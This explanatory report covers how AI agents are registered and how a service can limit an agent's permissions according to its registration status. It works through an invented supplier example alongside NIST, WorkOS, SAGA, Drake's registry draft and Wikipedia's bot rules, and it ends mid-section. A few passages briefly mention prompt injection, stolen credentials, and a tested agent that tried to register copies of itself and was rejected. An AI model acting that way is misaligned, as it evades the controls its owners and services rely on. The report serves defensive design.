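# Registration Status of AI Agents as a Basis for Limiting Their Permissions

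## What an AI agent's identity and registration status are

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, accounts or other services. It can book a flight, edit a file or place an order, whereas a chatbot only answers the person typing to it. When an agent acts on another company's website, that company has to decide how much to let it do, often while knowing very little about it. One basis for the decision is the agent's registration status, meaning whether anyone has entered it in a record, what the record contains, and how much of that someone has checked. On this basis, an agent with a verified owner who will pay for its mistakes gets more permissions than one identified only by a number.

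The need for such records is partly legal. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei et al., 2025) points out that agents are not legal entities. Nobody can sue an agent or collect a debt from it, so courts and contracts can deal with its actions only once someone has linked them to a person or company. The paper compares this with cars, which number plates and registries link to drivers. The link can be kept private. A trusted intermediary could hold the owner's name and release it only for legal action, or could confirm only that a real person is responsible.

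### The parties, and the two decisions a service makes

An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Security engineers also use "principal" for anything that can hold an identity, including the agent itself, but here the term has only the narrower sense. The relying party is the service that checks the agent's identity and decides what to allow.

This report often uses the invented example of a small design office whose agent buys paper, ink and drawing materials from an online supplier. The office is the principal and the supplier is the relying party.

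Registration means entering the agent in a record that gives it an identifier and, where required, facts about its owner, purpose and software. In *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents*, Kalyanasundaram wants the record to hold a unique identifier, the agent's purpose, the model version, a trust tier and a "liable party", meaning the human or team accountable for what the agent does. Kalyanasundaram treats the identifier and the liable party as non-negotiable, because accountability depends on the identifier and somebody must answer for the agent's actions.

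A registered agent also needs a credential, which is the key, token or certificate it uses to prove its identity. When the purchasing agent sends an order, the supplier first uses the credential for authentication, which means establishing who is asking, say agent number 4471. The supplier then handles authorization, which means deciding whether that agent may do what it asks, in this case whether 4471 may spend €30 on ink today. These decisions are separate, so an agent can pass authentication and still have no right to order anything. They are easy to confuse because a person who logs in to a shop can usually start buying at once. Registration status is one of the facts the supplier considers when deciding on authorization.

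### What "the agent" refers to

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a review of about 80 sources, separates four levels of identity that people tend to lump together under a label like "agent number 4471".

At the model level, an agent's identity consists of its model's weights (the numbers that hold its learned behaviour), architecture and training history. Two deployments of the same weights have the same identity at this level, even if they behave differently. The closest thing to an identity document is a model card, in which the developer describes the model's training data, intended use and test results. The card provides no cryptographic proof that the model now running is the one it describes.

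The agent level, in Otsuka and colleagues' narrower sense of "agent", is the configured agent, which consists of the system prompt (the standing instructions that shape the model's role), any persona, the tools it can use and the credentials it holds. All of these can change. Most identity-related weaknesses arise at this level, since an attacker can insert instructions into a prompt or steal a credential without altering the model.

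The workload level is the running instance, one process on one host. SPIFFE, an open framework for giving identities to software, covers this level. An issuing authority checks properties of the process, then gives it a short-lived certificate. One configuration may run as thousands of processes at once, and the certificates distinguish them but provide no assurance about what any of them will do next.

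Finally, delegated identity is authority that comes from a person or organisation. The agent usually holds this authority through a token, such as one issued under OAuth, the standard that lets a user authorise one application to act on their account with another. If the agent passes part of its authority to a second agent, the second agent's permissions may be narrower than the first's but must never be broader. Otsuka and colleagues concede that delegation fits awkwardly in the list, because a model, a configured agent or a process can each hold delegated authority. They list it separately because no deployed standard yet verifies a chain of several delegations.

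The purchasing agent shows why the levels matter. Suppose the office asks its IT contractor to make the agent prefer recycled paper. The contractor edits the system prompt and restarts the process, which now runs on a different server. The configuration and the running instance have changed, but the weights and the agent's permission to spend the office's money have not, which raises the question of whether this is still agent 4471.

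That depends on what the supplier checks. If it checks only a token that shows the office's permission, and anyone holding the token can present it, the supplier will notice no change. If it tied the registration to the old process's certificate, it will not recognize the new process. The token would also look the same if an intruder had edited the prompt to send the parcels to another address. A registration therefore means little until one knows which level somebody verified. It is harder to decide which changes should make an agent lose its status, a question that comes up again with copies and model updates.

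### Temporary, partial and complete registration

Registration status is how far an agent's registration has gone. This report uses three labels, in increasing order: temporary, partial and complete. They were chosen for convenience. No standard defines them, and real systems use other names and sometimes more levels. The limits in the right-hand column below are the invented supplier's.

| Status | What stands behind the agent | What the purchasing agent may do |
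|---|---|---|
| Temporary | A short-lived identifier, with no verified person or organisation | Read the catalogue for 24 hours |
| Partial | A lasting identifier with some facts verified, such as a consenting user or a hardware key, but not all that the service or the law asks for | Order up to €50 a day |
| Complete | A lasting identifier with every required fact verified, including an answerable owner and, in some schemes, a financial guarantee | Order up to €2,000 a day |

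Each limit is a permission ceiling, the most an agent with that status may do regardless of what its principal is allowed to do. Even if the office has an annual budget of €100,000, an agent with partial status can spend at most €50 a day on its behalf.

A temporary registration barely counts as a registration under Kalyanasundaram's test, because it has no liable party. The supplier in the example accepts this because an agent that can only read the catalogue cannot run up debt. Partial status exposes the supplier to losses, which the ceiling limits. If every order went unpaid for 30 days, the supplier would lose goods worth €1,500 at partial status and €60,000 at complete status. The supplier therefore accepts the larger risk only when there is an owner it can pursue.

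A registration is complete when it includes every required fact, and the agent's conduct is not one of those facts. The same model weights can produce different outputs from the same inputs, so, as Otsuka and colleagues put it, a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. A purchasing agent with a complete registration may still order 400 ink cartridges by mistake, but the supplier will know whom to contact about the order.

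### Why rules for human accounts fit badly

Services have long graded their human customers, and banks must check who a customer is, but these practices may not carry over directly to AI agents. The risk group of the Kantara Initiative, an industry body for digital identity, planned to extend its existing framework of identity risks to cover agents but found that it needed a separate one, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*.

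The trouble is partly that agents are easy to replace. A person has one legal name and perhaps two phone numbers, so losing an account is a serious setback. But setting up another agent costs almost nothing, and anyone can do it without going through a standard process for issuing credentials. Agents are also easy to copy, since whoever holds a model's weights can run many instances of it at once. Otsuka and colleagues argue that the uniqueness of an instance can't be enforced without binding it to hardware.

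Agents' short lifespans can also make them hard to check. *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (Coalition for Secure AI, 2026) observes that conventional identity management assumes long-lived human accounts, whereas agents are short-lived, update themselves and may act for many users at once. If the supplier needs two working days to check a new customer's papers, an agent that exists for four minutes will never get through. The supplier would have to check something that outlasts the agent, such as its owner. The Coalition would give each agent a short-lived, unique identity bound to claims that others can verify, such as a signature over its current code and model, and would have services check those claims again at every critical operation.

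An AI agent can also place orders much faster than a person. A shop can review suspicious orders once a day because a human customer places only a limited number. If the purchasing agent placed a €5 order every second, it would reach the €50 ceiling in ten seconds. The ceiling protects the supplier only if software applies it to each order as it arrives, because an employee who reads the log the next morning is too late to prevent the loss.

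Asking the principal to approve every step doesn't solve this. Fisher and Galluzzo, who work on digital identity at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), discuss the problem in *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 NIST post. They compare too many approval requests to a known attack in which criminals flood someone with login prompts until the victim taps "approve". A principal who is asked too often learns to click "allow" without reading the request, so the approval is not evidence of what the principal wanted.

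Many organisations do not yet face these difficulties because they give their agents no identity of their own. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys (secret strings that let any holder call a service). Others let the agent use a person's login. Kalyanasundaram writes that logs then attribute the agent's actions to that person, and the agent can do everything the person is allowed to do, however narrow its task. In the example, if the office manager typed her own password into the agent, the supplier would mistake the agent for her and apply the rules for her account, not those for any of the three statuses. A service can limit agents by registration status only if it can first tell that it is dealing with an agent.

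People in the field disagree about how much of the agent identity problem is new. Otsuka and colleagues want identity systems for agents designed from first principles because, they argue, extending systems built for humans produces systematic failures. Kalyanasundaram would extend the existing standards for login, delegation and account administration, and create new ones only as a last resort. Fisher and Galluzzo also lean toward extension, and most of the faults they list, such as shared passwords and keys that never expire, are decades old. The case for extension looks stronger for the mechanics of credentials. Otsuka and colleagues themselves rate the standards for authenticating running software as ready for production, and find the worst gaps in chains of delegation and in governance. Their objection to extending human systems is more persuasive for trust. Years of good conduct under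 one verified name help predict how a person will behave, but may be of little use in predicting the behavior of an agent whose instructions recently changed.

### NIST's statement of the problem

The official statement of the problem in the United States is a February 2026 concept paper from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) describe agents as systems that can decide and act with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals. They write that organisations need to work out how identification, authentication and authorization apply to such systems if agents are to be "known, trusted, and properly governed".

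Much of the paper consists of questions, and several concern registration. What information is essential to an agent's identity? Should that identity last or expire with the task? Should it be tied to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries, and how would anyone enforce that? How can an organisation grant an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict at deployment what it will need to do?

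Booth and colleagues proposed a project narrower than their questions. It covered only agents inside enterprises, where the organisation controls both the agent and the systems it reaches, and explicitly left external agents from untrusted sources for later. For the supplier, the purchasing agent is one of these external agents. Fisher and Galluzzo acknowledged in August that consumer-facing services have a harder job, because they have little or no control over the agent's identity and sometimes cannot distinguish it from a person. They mentioned work at the FIDO standards body on authenticators for agents that can be bound to a user's identity, and said it was at an early stage.

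The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). Galluzzo told a conference that most respondents would rather adapt existing standards than replace them, as Biometric Update reported in *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. He also said that the NCCoE had decided to include consumer-facing uses and would start by identifying agents, distinguishing them from people and establishing who had delegated what to them.

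In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on 27 October, sets out ten principles for enterprise and consumer settings. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own accountable identity, distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, humans should be involved when the stakes are higher, and there should be a tamper-evident record of what it did.

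Organisations are to apply the tenets according to the risk of the agent's transactions, its environment and the data and tools it can use. A supplier setting limits needs to consider both the risk of what an agent is about to do and its registration status, which indicates how much others know about it.

NIST acknowledges that today's standards and technology do not yet fully meet every tenet. It plans to publish a practice guide with example systems. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, summarizes the comments and invites more on a rolling basis. ("SI" is "super intelligence", the term that a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.) Until the guide is published, a supplier that wants to admit other people's agents has NIST's principles but no worked example from NIST.

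## How an agent registers and what raises its status

An agent's status rises when someone checks another fact about it. The check may concern the person behind the agent, the key it signs with or the hardware that stores the key. Three published procedures show how different these checks are in practice.

All three depend on digital signatures. A signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed a message and that nobody has altered it since.

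### WorkOS: a user claims the agent

WorkOS sells login software to other online services. Its *Agent Registration* documents a procedure that lets an agent register before anyone has vouched for it. Suppose the ink supplier uses this software and the purchasing agent has never contacted the supplier. The supplier's server rejects the agent's first request, but the rejection points to a machine-readable file that lists the registration addresses. The supplier can also publish an instruction file with ready-made commands, so the agent can register without a person reading the documentation for it.

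The agent sends an "anonymous" registration request, which needs no name, email address or key. The only check WorkOS lists for this type is that the request is well formed. The agent immediately receives a claim token for later use and a signed assertion, which is a statement from the server that the registration exists. It exchanges the assertion for an access token or an API key and can then start work with the limited permissions the supplier allows. The registration is temporary, since the supplier can recognise the agent's registration number but does not know who is behind it.

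To raise the status, a user has to claim the agent:

1. The agent sends its claim token to the server, receives a link and passes the link to the office manager.
2. The manager opens the link and signs in. If the agent registered with an email address, the server checks that hers matches.
3. The page shows her a short code, such as BCDF-GHJK, and she gives it to the agent.
4. The agent submits the code with its claim token. The server refuses if the code is wrong or has expired, if the manager has not yet signed in and viewed it, or if someone has already claimed the registration.
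5. The server issues a new assertion and a refresh token. It delivers them only once, so the agent has to save them.

The process resembles linking a television to a streaming account, except that there the television shows the code and the person types it into a web page. Here the code appears only to a signed-in user, and the agent must get it from her. A correct code therefore shows that the agent is in contact with that user, unless someone has tricked her into giving the code away. From then on, the agent's access tokens identify both the agent's registration and the user who authorised the agent.

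An agent that already knows the user's email address can start registration with it instead, but it gets no assertion until the user completes the claim. WorkOS recommends allowing only this route when the data, such as private documents, belong to individual users. Anonymous registration suits data that belong to a whole organisation. An agent can also use its refresh token to replace an assertion that is about to expire. This keeps the registration active but doesn't raise its status, because nobody has checked anything new.

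A claimed agent has a partial registration. The claim shows that someone who controls an account accepted the agent, but an account may require only a working email address, and nobody has examined the agent's model or prompt. If a service displays the code on its own pages instead of WorkOS's, WorkOS still compares the email addresses but cannot tell who is viewing the code, so the claim is only as reliable as the service's login.

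### SAGA: the user signs the agent's keys

*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) reverses the order by requiring a person to register before any agent can. The system is designed for agents that run on people's own devices and contact one another. A central service, called the Provider, keeps one registry of users and another of agents.

The user's identifier is her email address. She sets a passphrase and generates a pair of signing keys. An outside certificate authority issues a certificate that ties her public key to the address. The Provider then has an external identity service verify her identity and confirm that she is human. If the service confirms both and the address has no account yet, the Provider opens one.

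She can now register the purchasing agent. Its identifier combines her email address with a name she chooses, such as "purchasing". She generates a key pair for its encrypted connections, a long-term key pair for access control, and a batch of one-time keys that other agents will use up when they contact it. The private keys stay with the agent. She then signs a statement that covers the public keys and the agent's address, which consists of a device name and network details:

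*U* = Sign<sub>user</sub>(identifier, address, connection key, access-control key, Provider's key)

If anyone later changes one of these items, the signature no longer matches. The list includes the Provider's key so that the signature also shows where she registered the agent. She signs each one-time key separately, logs in to the Provider and submits everything except the private keys.

The Provider checks that no other agent has the same identifier or address, and that the certificate and her signatures are valid. It stores the record and returns a signature of its own:

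*P* = Sign<sub>Provider</sub>(identifier, certificate, address, access-control key, *U*)

The agent shows *P* when it first contacts another agent, which can then verify that the user vouched for these keys and that the Provider accepted them. Syros and colleagues tested an impostor that presented another agent's *P*, and it failed the check because its details did not match the signed ones. Registering an agent took about 15 milliseconds of computation on the user's side and 213 on the Provider's, so the cryptography would add little delay.

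The protocol's weak point is the check that the user is human. Syros and colleagues describe this check as a crucial assumption, because without it agents could register other agents with no person involved. When they tested an agent that tried to register copies of itself, it failed human verification and the Provider rejected it. But they had assumed that attackers could not get around that verification, so the test shows that the protocol enforces the rule but doesn't show how well an identity service can tell a person from a capable agent. Their prototype also used a certificate authority that was part of the Provider, so it did not test the independent authority the design calls for.

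SAGA gives other parties better evidence of the user's involvement than a WorkOS claim does, because her signature covers the exact keys the agent will use. It provides less evidence about the device, because the device name in the record is whatever she typed, and someone who copied the agent's private keys to another computer could still sign with them.

### Drake's draft: hardware sets the tier

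*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) grades agents by how well hardware protects their keys. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Drake is the only author, no IETF group has adopted the draft, and it is not a standard. In April Drake intended it for the standards track, but the latest version, dated 27 October 2026, is intended only as "experimental". The implementations it lists are all Drake's own: a registrar in beta testing, and an email service and a chat platform that accept its credentials.

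Under the draft, competing registrars would check agents' evidence and a single worldwide registry would store the results. Each agent would get a permanent identifier made of 20 random consonants and could prove its identity at one of five tiers.

| Tier | Where the agent's key is | What the registrar checks | What the tier supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign | A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a computer's security chip or its firmware equivalent | The manufacturer's certificate, and that this TPM created the agent's key | The key is very hard to extract, and each TPM can back only one identity |
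| Portable | A smart card or security key | The manufacturer's signed statement that the key was made on the device and cannot leave it, with the serial number | The key is very hard to extract, and each device can back only one identity |
| Enclave | A protected area of a processor | The vendor's attestation where there is one, otherwise little more than that the agent holds the key | The key is hard to extract only if the vendor attests to it, and one device can back many identities |
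| Virtual | A key store run by a cloud provider or by virtual-machine software | The provider's evidence | Protection depends on the provider, who can create more keys at will |
| Declared | Ordinary software | That the agent holds the key | No hardware protection |

For the sovereign tier, the registrar has to rule out an agent that shows a genuine TPM's certificate but keeps its signing key in ordinary software. Every TPM has an endorsement key, which the manufacturer certifies. The registrar encrypts a random secret so that only the TPM with that endorsement key can recover it. It then sends the TPM two commands, one to regenerate the endorsement key, which has to match the certificate, and one to create the agent's signing key. Each reply includes a code calculated from the secret, and a valid code proves that the reply came from inside the certified TPM. Finally, the registry checks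 a fingerprint of the endorsement key and rejects the enrolment if the same TPM has ever backed another identity. Drake's own registrar still uses an earlier method, and Drake has tried the new one only in a proof of concept on four TPMs.

An agent can reach the enclave tier without proof that its key is in an enclave. Some platforms offer no way to attest a key's location to an outside registrar. The registrar may then accept the first key it sees, an approach called trust on first use, and rely on the agent's software to report where the key is. Drake's registrar uses this method for Apple devices, and Drake acknowledges that a software key could produce exactly the same exchange. An enclave agent accepted this way may therefore have no better protection than a declared one.

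An agent can raise its tier later. To move from a software key to a TPM, it signs the same fresh challenge with both keys, which proves that it controls both. The registry then permanently disables the software key, because a thief who had copied it could otherwise take over an identity with sovereign status. An agent can't move to weaker hardware under the same identity.

No tier requires an owner, and Drake writes that the system accommodates human operators but does not need them. The April version included an optional field for the operator's email address in the agent's record. The October version bars such details from the record, though a registrar may collect them separately. An agent could therefore reach the sovereign tier without anyone being answerable for it, and a supplier that requires a liable party would have to treat its registration as partial.

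### What each kind of evidence proves

The three procedures collect different evidence, and none collects everything the supplier might want to know.

| Evidence | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Control of a key | The agent can sign with the key that someone registered | Who holds the key, and whether there are copies |
| A user's consent | Someone in control of an account accepted the agent | The user's legal name, and whether she understood what the agent would do |
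| Possession of a device | The key is inside a particular physical device | Who is using the device, and for what |
| The owner's legal identity | A named person or company is behind the agent | Whether the owner can pay for damage or is supervising the agent |
| The software running | A computer loaded a particular program | What the program will do with its next input |

SAGA and all of Drake's tiers establish that an agent controls a key. WorkOS relies on tokens instead. A service can accept a token after checking only its signature and expiry date, so a thief who has copied the token can use it too. Drake requires the agent to sign every request, or at least every connection, with the key named in its token, so a copied token is useless without the key.

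None of the three requires a legal identity in the agent's record. SAGA comes closest because an outside identity service checks the user, but the record contains only an email address, a certificate and a hashed passphrase. The supplier would probably have to ask the identity service to find out whom to sue.

The procedures also do not cover the agent's software, although a TPM can provide evidence about it. When a computer starts, each program can store the next program's hash (a short digital fingerprint) in the TPM before running that program. The TPM signs the results, and a relying party compares them with those of an approved version. In April Drake proposed combining this check with registration for robots, so that a fleet manager could notice if someone had tampered with an update. The October version treats software checks separately and warns that a tier is not evidence about an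 agent's software, model or safety.

A software check would help the ink supplier less than the fleet manager. If the purchasing agent uses a model hosted by another company, measurements of the office's computer do not cover the model. Even if the model runs locally, a measurement taken at start-up cannot include instructions that the agent reads on a web page an hour later.

The supplier also depends on the registrar's checks, because under Drake's scheme it normally receives only a token in which the registrar states the agent's tier. Drake concedes that a dishonest registrar could label software keys as hardware keys, and that the central registry could not detect this from the fingerprints. The supplier might therefore prefer a declared tier from a regularly audited registrar to a sovereign tier from one it doesn't know.

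### NIST's older scheme for people

NIST's Digital Identity Guidelines (SP 800-63-4, 2025) define three identity assurance levels, which measure how thoroughly someone has checked that an applicant is who she claims to be.

At level 1, the organisation checking a person's identity compares details such as their name with credible records and takes some steps to link those details to the person. Level 2 requires more evidence and stricter checks that the evidence is genuine and belongs to the person. At level 3, a trained representative deals with the person directly in an on-site session and collects a biometric, such as a fingerprint or a facial image.

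These levels concern the applicant's identity. A separate set, the authenticator assurance levels, grades how securely she logs in afterwards. The highest requires a key that nobody can export from its device. A third set covers how one organisation passes the results to another. In 2017 NIST split what had been a single four-level scale for proofing and login, partly because a service may need a very secure login from someone whose name it doesn't need to know, such as the user of an anonymous health forum.

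Drake's tiers resemble the levels for logging in, because they grade how well a key is protected and include no passport check. An agent has no passport, but its owner may have one, so a service could record that the owner passed identity assurance level 2 while the agent signs with a software key. Recording the two grades separately would give the supplier more information than one combined score. Companies would still need to be checked by other means, because the identity assurance levels apply only to individual people, and the purchasing agent's principal is a design office.

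### Does better evidence justify more permission?

An additional check on an agent does not always justify giving it more permissions. In April, Drake suggested that a high-security financial service might accept only the sovereign and portable tiers. This restriction makes sense if the main concern is stolen keys, but less sense if the concern is mistakes, because keeping an agent's key in a TPM does not make the agent less likely to misread a decimal point.

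Suppose that of every 100 orders worth €2,000 each, the agent places two by mistake and an impostor with a stolen key places one, and that the supplier loses the full value of those three orders. The average loss is then €60 per order, with €40 from mistakes and €20 from impostors.

Suppose the supplier knows the owner's legal identity and recovers the cost of nine mistakes out of ten, but the owner refuses to pay for impostors' orders. The average loss falls to €24, with €4 from mistakes and €20 from impostors. If the supplier instead requires a TPM that stops nine impostors out of ten, the loss is €40 plus €2, or €42. With both, it is €6. Knowing the owner's identity saves €36, twice the €18 that the TPM saves, but the TPM would save more if theft were common and mistakes were rare, so no single ranking of the evidence can be right for both cases.

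Knowing who owns an agent is also more useful when money can repair the damage. An owner can pay for unwanted ink, but no payment will restore a deleted archive that had no backup or make a leaked customer list secret again. For actions like these, the supplier has much less reason to raise an agent's permission limit just because it knows the owner.

A more basic objection is that even a complete registration does not guarantee good conduct. A fraudster can buy a security key, sign in to an account and claim an agent, and Syros and colleagues assume that attackers will register malicious agents under their own names. Drake accepts the objection and describes the registry as "a birth certificate office, not a police department", which leaves judgements about conduct to other services.

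The usual argument for registration is that it shows whom to hold to account. Chan and colleagues compare it with ride-hailing, where passengers are more willing to get into a stranger's car when the company has checked the driver's identity. A passenger who is harmed can then pursue the driver, and drivers know this, though the check doesn't make them better drivers. Linking an agent to a legal identity could also provide evidence that it made a contract on its principal's behalf. Responsibility may still be shared. If an employee's agent causes damage, the employee, the manager who reviewed the agent's work and their company may each be partly responsible.

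*MAGIQ* (Avizheh, Mallick and colleagues, 2026), a successor to SAGA, makes a related case for binding agents to users. In its example, a malicious agent asks an innocent one to write part of a program without revealing that the program is for an attack. The innocent agent's owner needs to be able to prove where the request came from. Registration alone does not prove this, so MAGIQ ties every message to the agent that sent it and, through the agent, to its user. Without such records, the supplier may know who owns the purchasing agent but be unable to prove that the agent placed a disputed order.

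The reply is good, but it applies only to some kinds of evidence. Accountability requires an owner whom the supplier can identify, reach and make pay. A verified company with assets in the supplier's country meets that condition. A claimed WorkOS account might lead to such an owner or only to a disposable email address, and a sovereign agent under Drake's scheme may have no known owner. A service that raises ceilings on grounds of accountability should therefore ask for the owner's legal identity before better hardware.

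### Certification of behaviour

Evidence about conduct would have to come from another source, such as the certificates Chan and colleagues propose. An agent's user, its developer or an independent auditor could issue these certificates, which contain claims about how the agent operates. A certificate might list the tools the agent can use, state how capable it is after any modifications, specify how much it may do without human review, or confirm that it deletes sensitive information after a task. The supplier could use this information directly, because an agent that cannot place an order over €500 without the manager's approval is a smaller risk than one that can, even if the same office owns both.

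Certificates could also give developers a reason to improve their agents, if services preferred agents certified to have certain safeguards. After an incident, an auditor might certify that an attacker had slipped instructions into the agent's input, which could help the owner get a transaction reversed.

The relying party would have to verify that the claim is true and that the certificate belongs to the agent making the request. Registration helps with the second check by giving the certificate a lasting identifier to cite. Drake intends the registry to be used this way, with certificates that cite an agent's identifier but stay outside its record.

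It is harder to check whether the claim is true. An auditor can confirm which tools an agent has by inspecting its configuration, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee that it will never break a safety rule. Chan and colleagues warn that certificates promising this could create a false sense of security. Some checks would also require access to the agent's logs, which may contain its user's private information. A claim about future behaviour may also become less reliable the longer the agent operates.

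Certifiers can fail too. Chan and colleagues recount that TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals to websites, claimed to verify the sites' privacy policies but often made no checks. They also cite evidence that sites with the seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. This is adverse selection, in which a seal that is easy to get attracts the businesses that most need to look respectable. If agent certificates were equally easy to get, a supplier that raised ceilings for certified agents could end up giving the most access to the least trustworthy agents. Chan and colleagues suggest overseeing certifiers and requiring them to disclose how they work.

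For some tasks, a service can check the result without predicting the agent's behaviour. A customer who can't judge a coding agent's reliability can still test the code it delivers. The supplier can compare an order for 400 ink cartridges with the office's usual five, and check with the manager before shipping.

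## How registration status limits what an agent may do

When the purchasing agent sends an order, the supplier's software has to accept or reject it based on a status of "partial registration." That status is only one limit on what the agent may do. The office manager's own authority is also limited, and she may have given the agent only part of it.

### Combining the limits

The agent may take an action only if all of these limits allow it:

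allowed actions = *P* ∩ *D* ∩ *C*(*s*)

*P* is the set of actions the principal may take, *D* is the set the principal has delegated to the agent, and *C*(*s*) is the permission ceiling for an agent with status *s*. The symbol ∩ means that an action has to be in all three sets. For amounts, the smallest figure applies:

spending limit = min(*p*, *d*, *c*(*s*))

Suppose the manager may spend €1,000 a day and delegates €500 of it to the agent, which has partial status and therefore a ceiling of €50. The agent can spend min(1,000, 500, 50) = €50 a day. If the office completes the registration, the ceiling rises to €2,000 and the limit becomes €500, because the manager's delegation is now the smallest figure. Better evidence about the agent would not raise the limit after that, and only the manager could raise it, by delegating more of her €1,000.

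The formula works only if someone can check each part of it. The supplier set the ceiling itself, and it can read the delegated amount if the agent's token includes it. But the manager's own limit may appear only in the office's accounts. If she mistakenly delegates €5,000 and nobody at the office notices, an agent with complete status could spend €2,000 a day, twice what she may spend herself.

Limits that cover different periods apply at the same time. For example, an agent limited to €50 a day and €200 a week has to stop after four days of maximum spending, even though the daily limit alone would let it order on the fifth.

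The formula also applies to each action separately, so it can miss harmful combinations. An agent might need to read customers' addresses for one task and send email for another. With both permissions, it could email the whole address list to a stranger. To prevent this, the supplier would have to forbid the combination or inspect outgoing messages.

### Ceilings in Vault and WorkOS

HashiCorp's *Agent registry* describes a product, Vault, that already combines limits this way. Vault stores passwords and keys and releases them to authorized people and programs. In its enterprise edition, an administrator can register an agent and attach "ceiling policies" to the record. When the agent makes a request on someone's behalf, Vault checks that person's policies and the agent's ceiling policies separately, and denies the request unless both allow it.

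Suppose the design office keeps its passwords in Vault. The manager may read and change the password for the supplier's shop. The agent's ceiling lets it read the shop password and the payroll password. When it acts for her, it can read the shop password but can't change it, because the ceiling doesn't include changes. It can't read the payroll password either, because she can't, and a ceiling can only reduce the permissions the agent gets from her.

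Unless an administrator opts out, Vault also adds a default ceiling that lets the agent read its own registry record but not edit it. Without this default, an agent working for an administrator could use the administrator's permissions to raise its own ceiling.

Vault's ceiling has two gaps that would matter to the supplier. It applies only when the agent acts for someone else, so when an agent acts under its own identity, only its ordinary policies limit it. Vault also treats any client without a registry record as something other than an agent, so an unregistered agent has no ceiling. A company that decides which programs get Vault identities might accept this, but a shop open to strangers needs to give unregistered agents the lowest ceiling.

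Vault's ceilings don't depend on how much anyone has verified about an agent, and an agent's record doesn't have to name an owner. An administrator could write one ceiling policy for each status, but would have to attach the right one to each agent.

WorkOS links an agent's permissions to its registration status. The supplier chooses what WorkOS calls an "untrusted" set of permissions for agents that no user has claimed, and a "trusted" set for claimed agents. The untrusted set might only let an agent read the catalogue, with ordering reserved for the trusted set. When an anonymous agent registers, the reply lists both sets, so the agent can work out whether it needs to ask a user to claim it.

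These sets contain named permissions, so the supplier's own software would still have to enforce a limit such as €50 a day. They also cover only two levels. To recognise complete registration, the supplier itself would have to record the owner's legal identity and apply a higher limit to agents with that record.

### Kinds of limit

The supplier needs several kinds of limit. A spending limit can prevent a large order, but stopping an agent from copying customer data requires a limit on data. The agent's status affects which limits are useful. The figures here are also invented.

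| Limit | Temporary | Partial | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Read | Read, order, cancel its own orders | Also change addresses and set up repeat orders |
| Data | The public catalogue | Orders placed by the user who claimed the agent | All the office's orders and invoices |
| Amount | €0 | €50 a day | €2,000 a day |
| Rate | 10 requests a minute | 30 requests a minute | 120 requests a minute |
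| Duration | 24 hours | 90 days, then the user confirms again | One year, then the supplier checks the facts again |
| Human approval | None, since there is nobody to ask | Any order to a new address | Any order over €500, and any new address |

For agents with temporary status, the supplier relies mainly on limits on actions and data for protection, because it has nobody to recover a loss from. Even reading the catalogue uses the supplier's computers, so these agents also need a low rate limit. The short duration clears out abandoned registrations, but an agent can register again the next day.

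Spending limits are most useful at partial status, where the supplier has some evidence but may not be able to collect a debt. At complete status the greater danger is harm that money can't repair, such as leaked invoices, so limits on data should rise more slowly than spending limits as status improves.

Human approval suits rare and costly actions, because people stop reading requests that come too often. If the purchasing agent places 40 orders a month and only two exceed €500, the manager can read both requests carefully.

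Approval is also more useful when the person who wants an action can't approve it alone. Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions* describes this arrangement for an agent that helps run systems in the Azure cloud. A standard user can ask the agent to act but can't approve the action. Other settings determine whether the agent has to ask before acting and which Azure resources it can reach. The office could likewise have the manager place large orders through the agent and her business partner approve them.

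### Wikipedia's account classes

The English-language Wikipedia has used graded permissions for about two decades, and it has rules for software as well as people.

| Account | How an editor gets it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary | Wikipedia creates it when someone edits without registering, and it expires after 90 days | Editing most existing articles |
| Newly registered | The editor chooses a username and password | Much the same, under a lasting name |
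| Autoconfirmed | 4 days and 10 edits, then automatic | Creating articles, renaming pages and editing lightly protected ones |
| Extended confirmed | 30 days and 500 edits, then automatic | Editing articles on some of the most disputed subjects |
| Bot | Volunteers approve a particular task | Automated edits for that task |

Bots gain approval through review, not just by waiting. An operator gives the bot its own account, identifies the account that runs it and submits a request describing the task. A group of experienced volunteers discusses the request, and usually allows a short trial and inspects the resulting edits. Approval covers the task described, and a completely new task usually needs another request. A bot that edits only its own or its operator's user pages generally needs no approval, because it can do little harm there.

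Wikipedia's bot policy also sets suggested speed limits of about one edit every ten seconds for routine work and one every five seconds for urgent work. Any administrator can block a bot that malfunctions or does something outside its approved task.

The bot rules are a better model for AI agents than the thresholds for people. At one edit every ten seconds, software can make 500 edits in 83 minutes, so the edit count would hardly delay it. The 30-day wait would delay it, but one person could open 100 accounts on the same day and wait for all of them at once. A reviewed trial is harder to pass in bulk, although it takes up volunteers' time. A trial is also a weaker guide to the later behavior of an AI agent than to that of a simple script, which usually handles its next thousand pages much as it handled the first fifty.

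Wikipedia can be generous to newcomers because anyone can undo a bad edit in seconds, while the supplier can't undo a delivery so easily. Wikipedia also never asks most editors for their legal names, which makes sense because the site can repair the damage itself. The supplier has to ask for legal names because it needs someone to pay for missing ink.

### How quickly a change takes effect

Wikipedia's own servers check the account before each edit, so a block stops the next one. A supplier that relies on tokens may take much longer to stop an agent.

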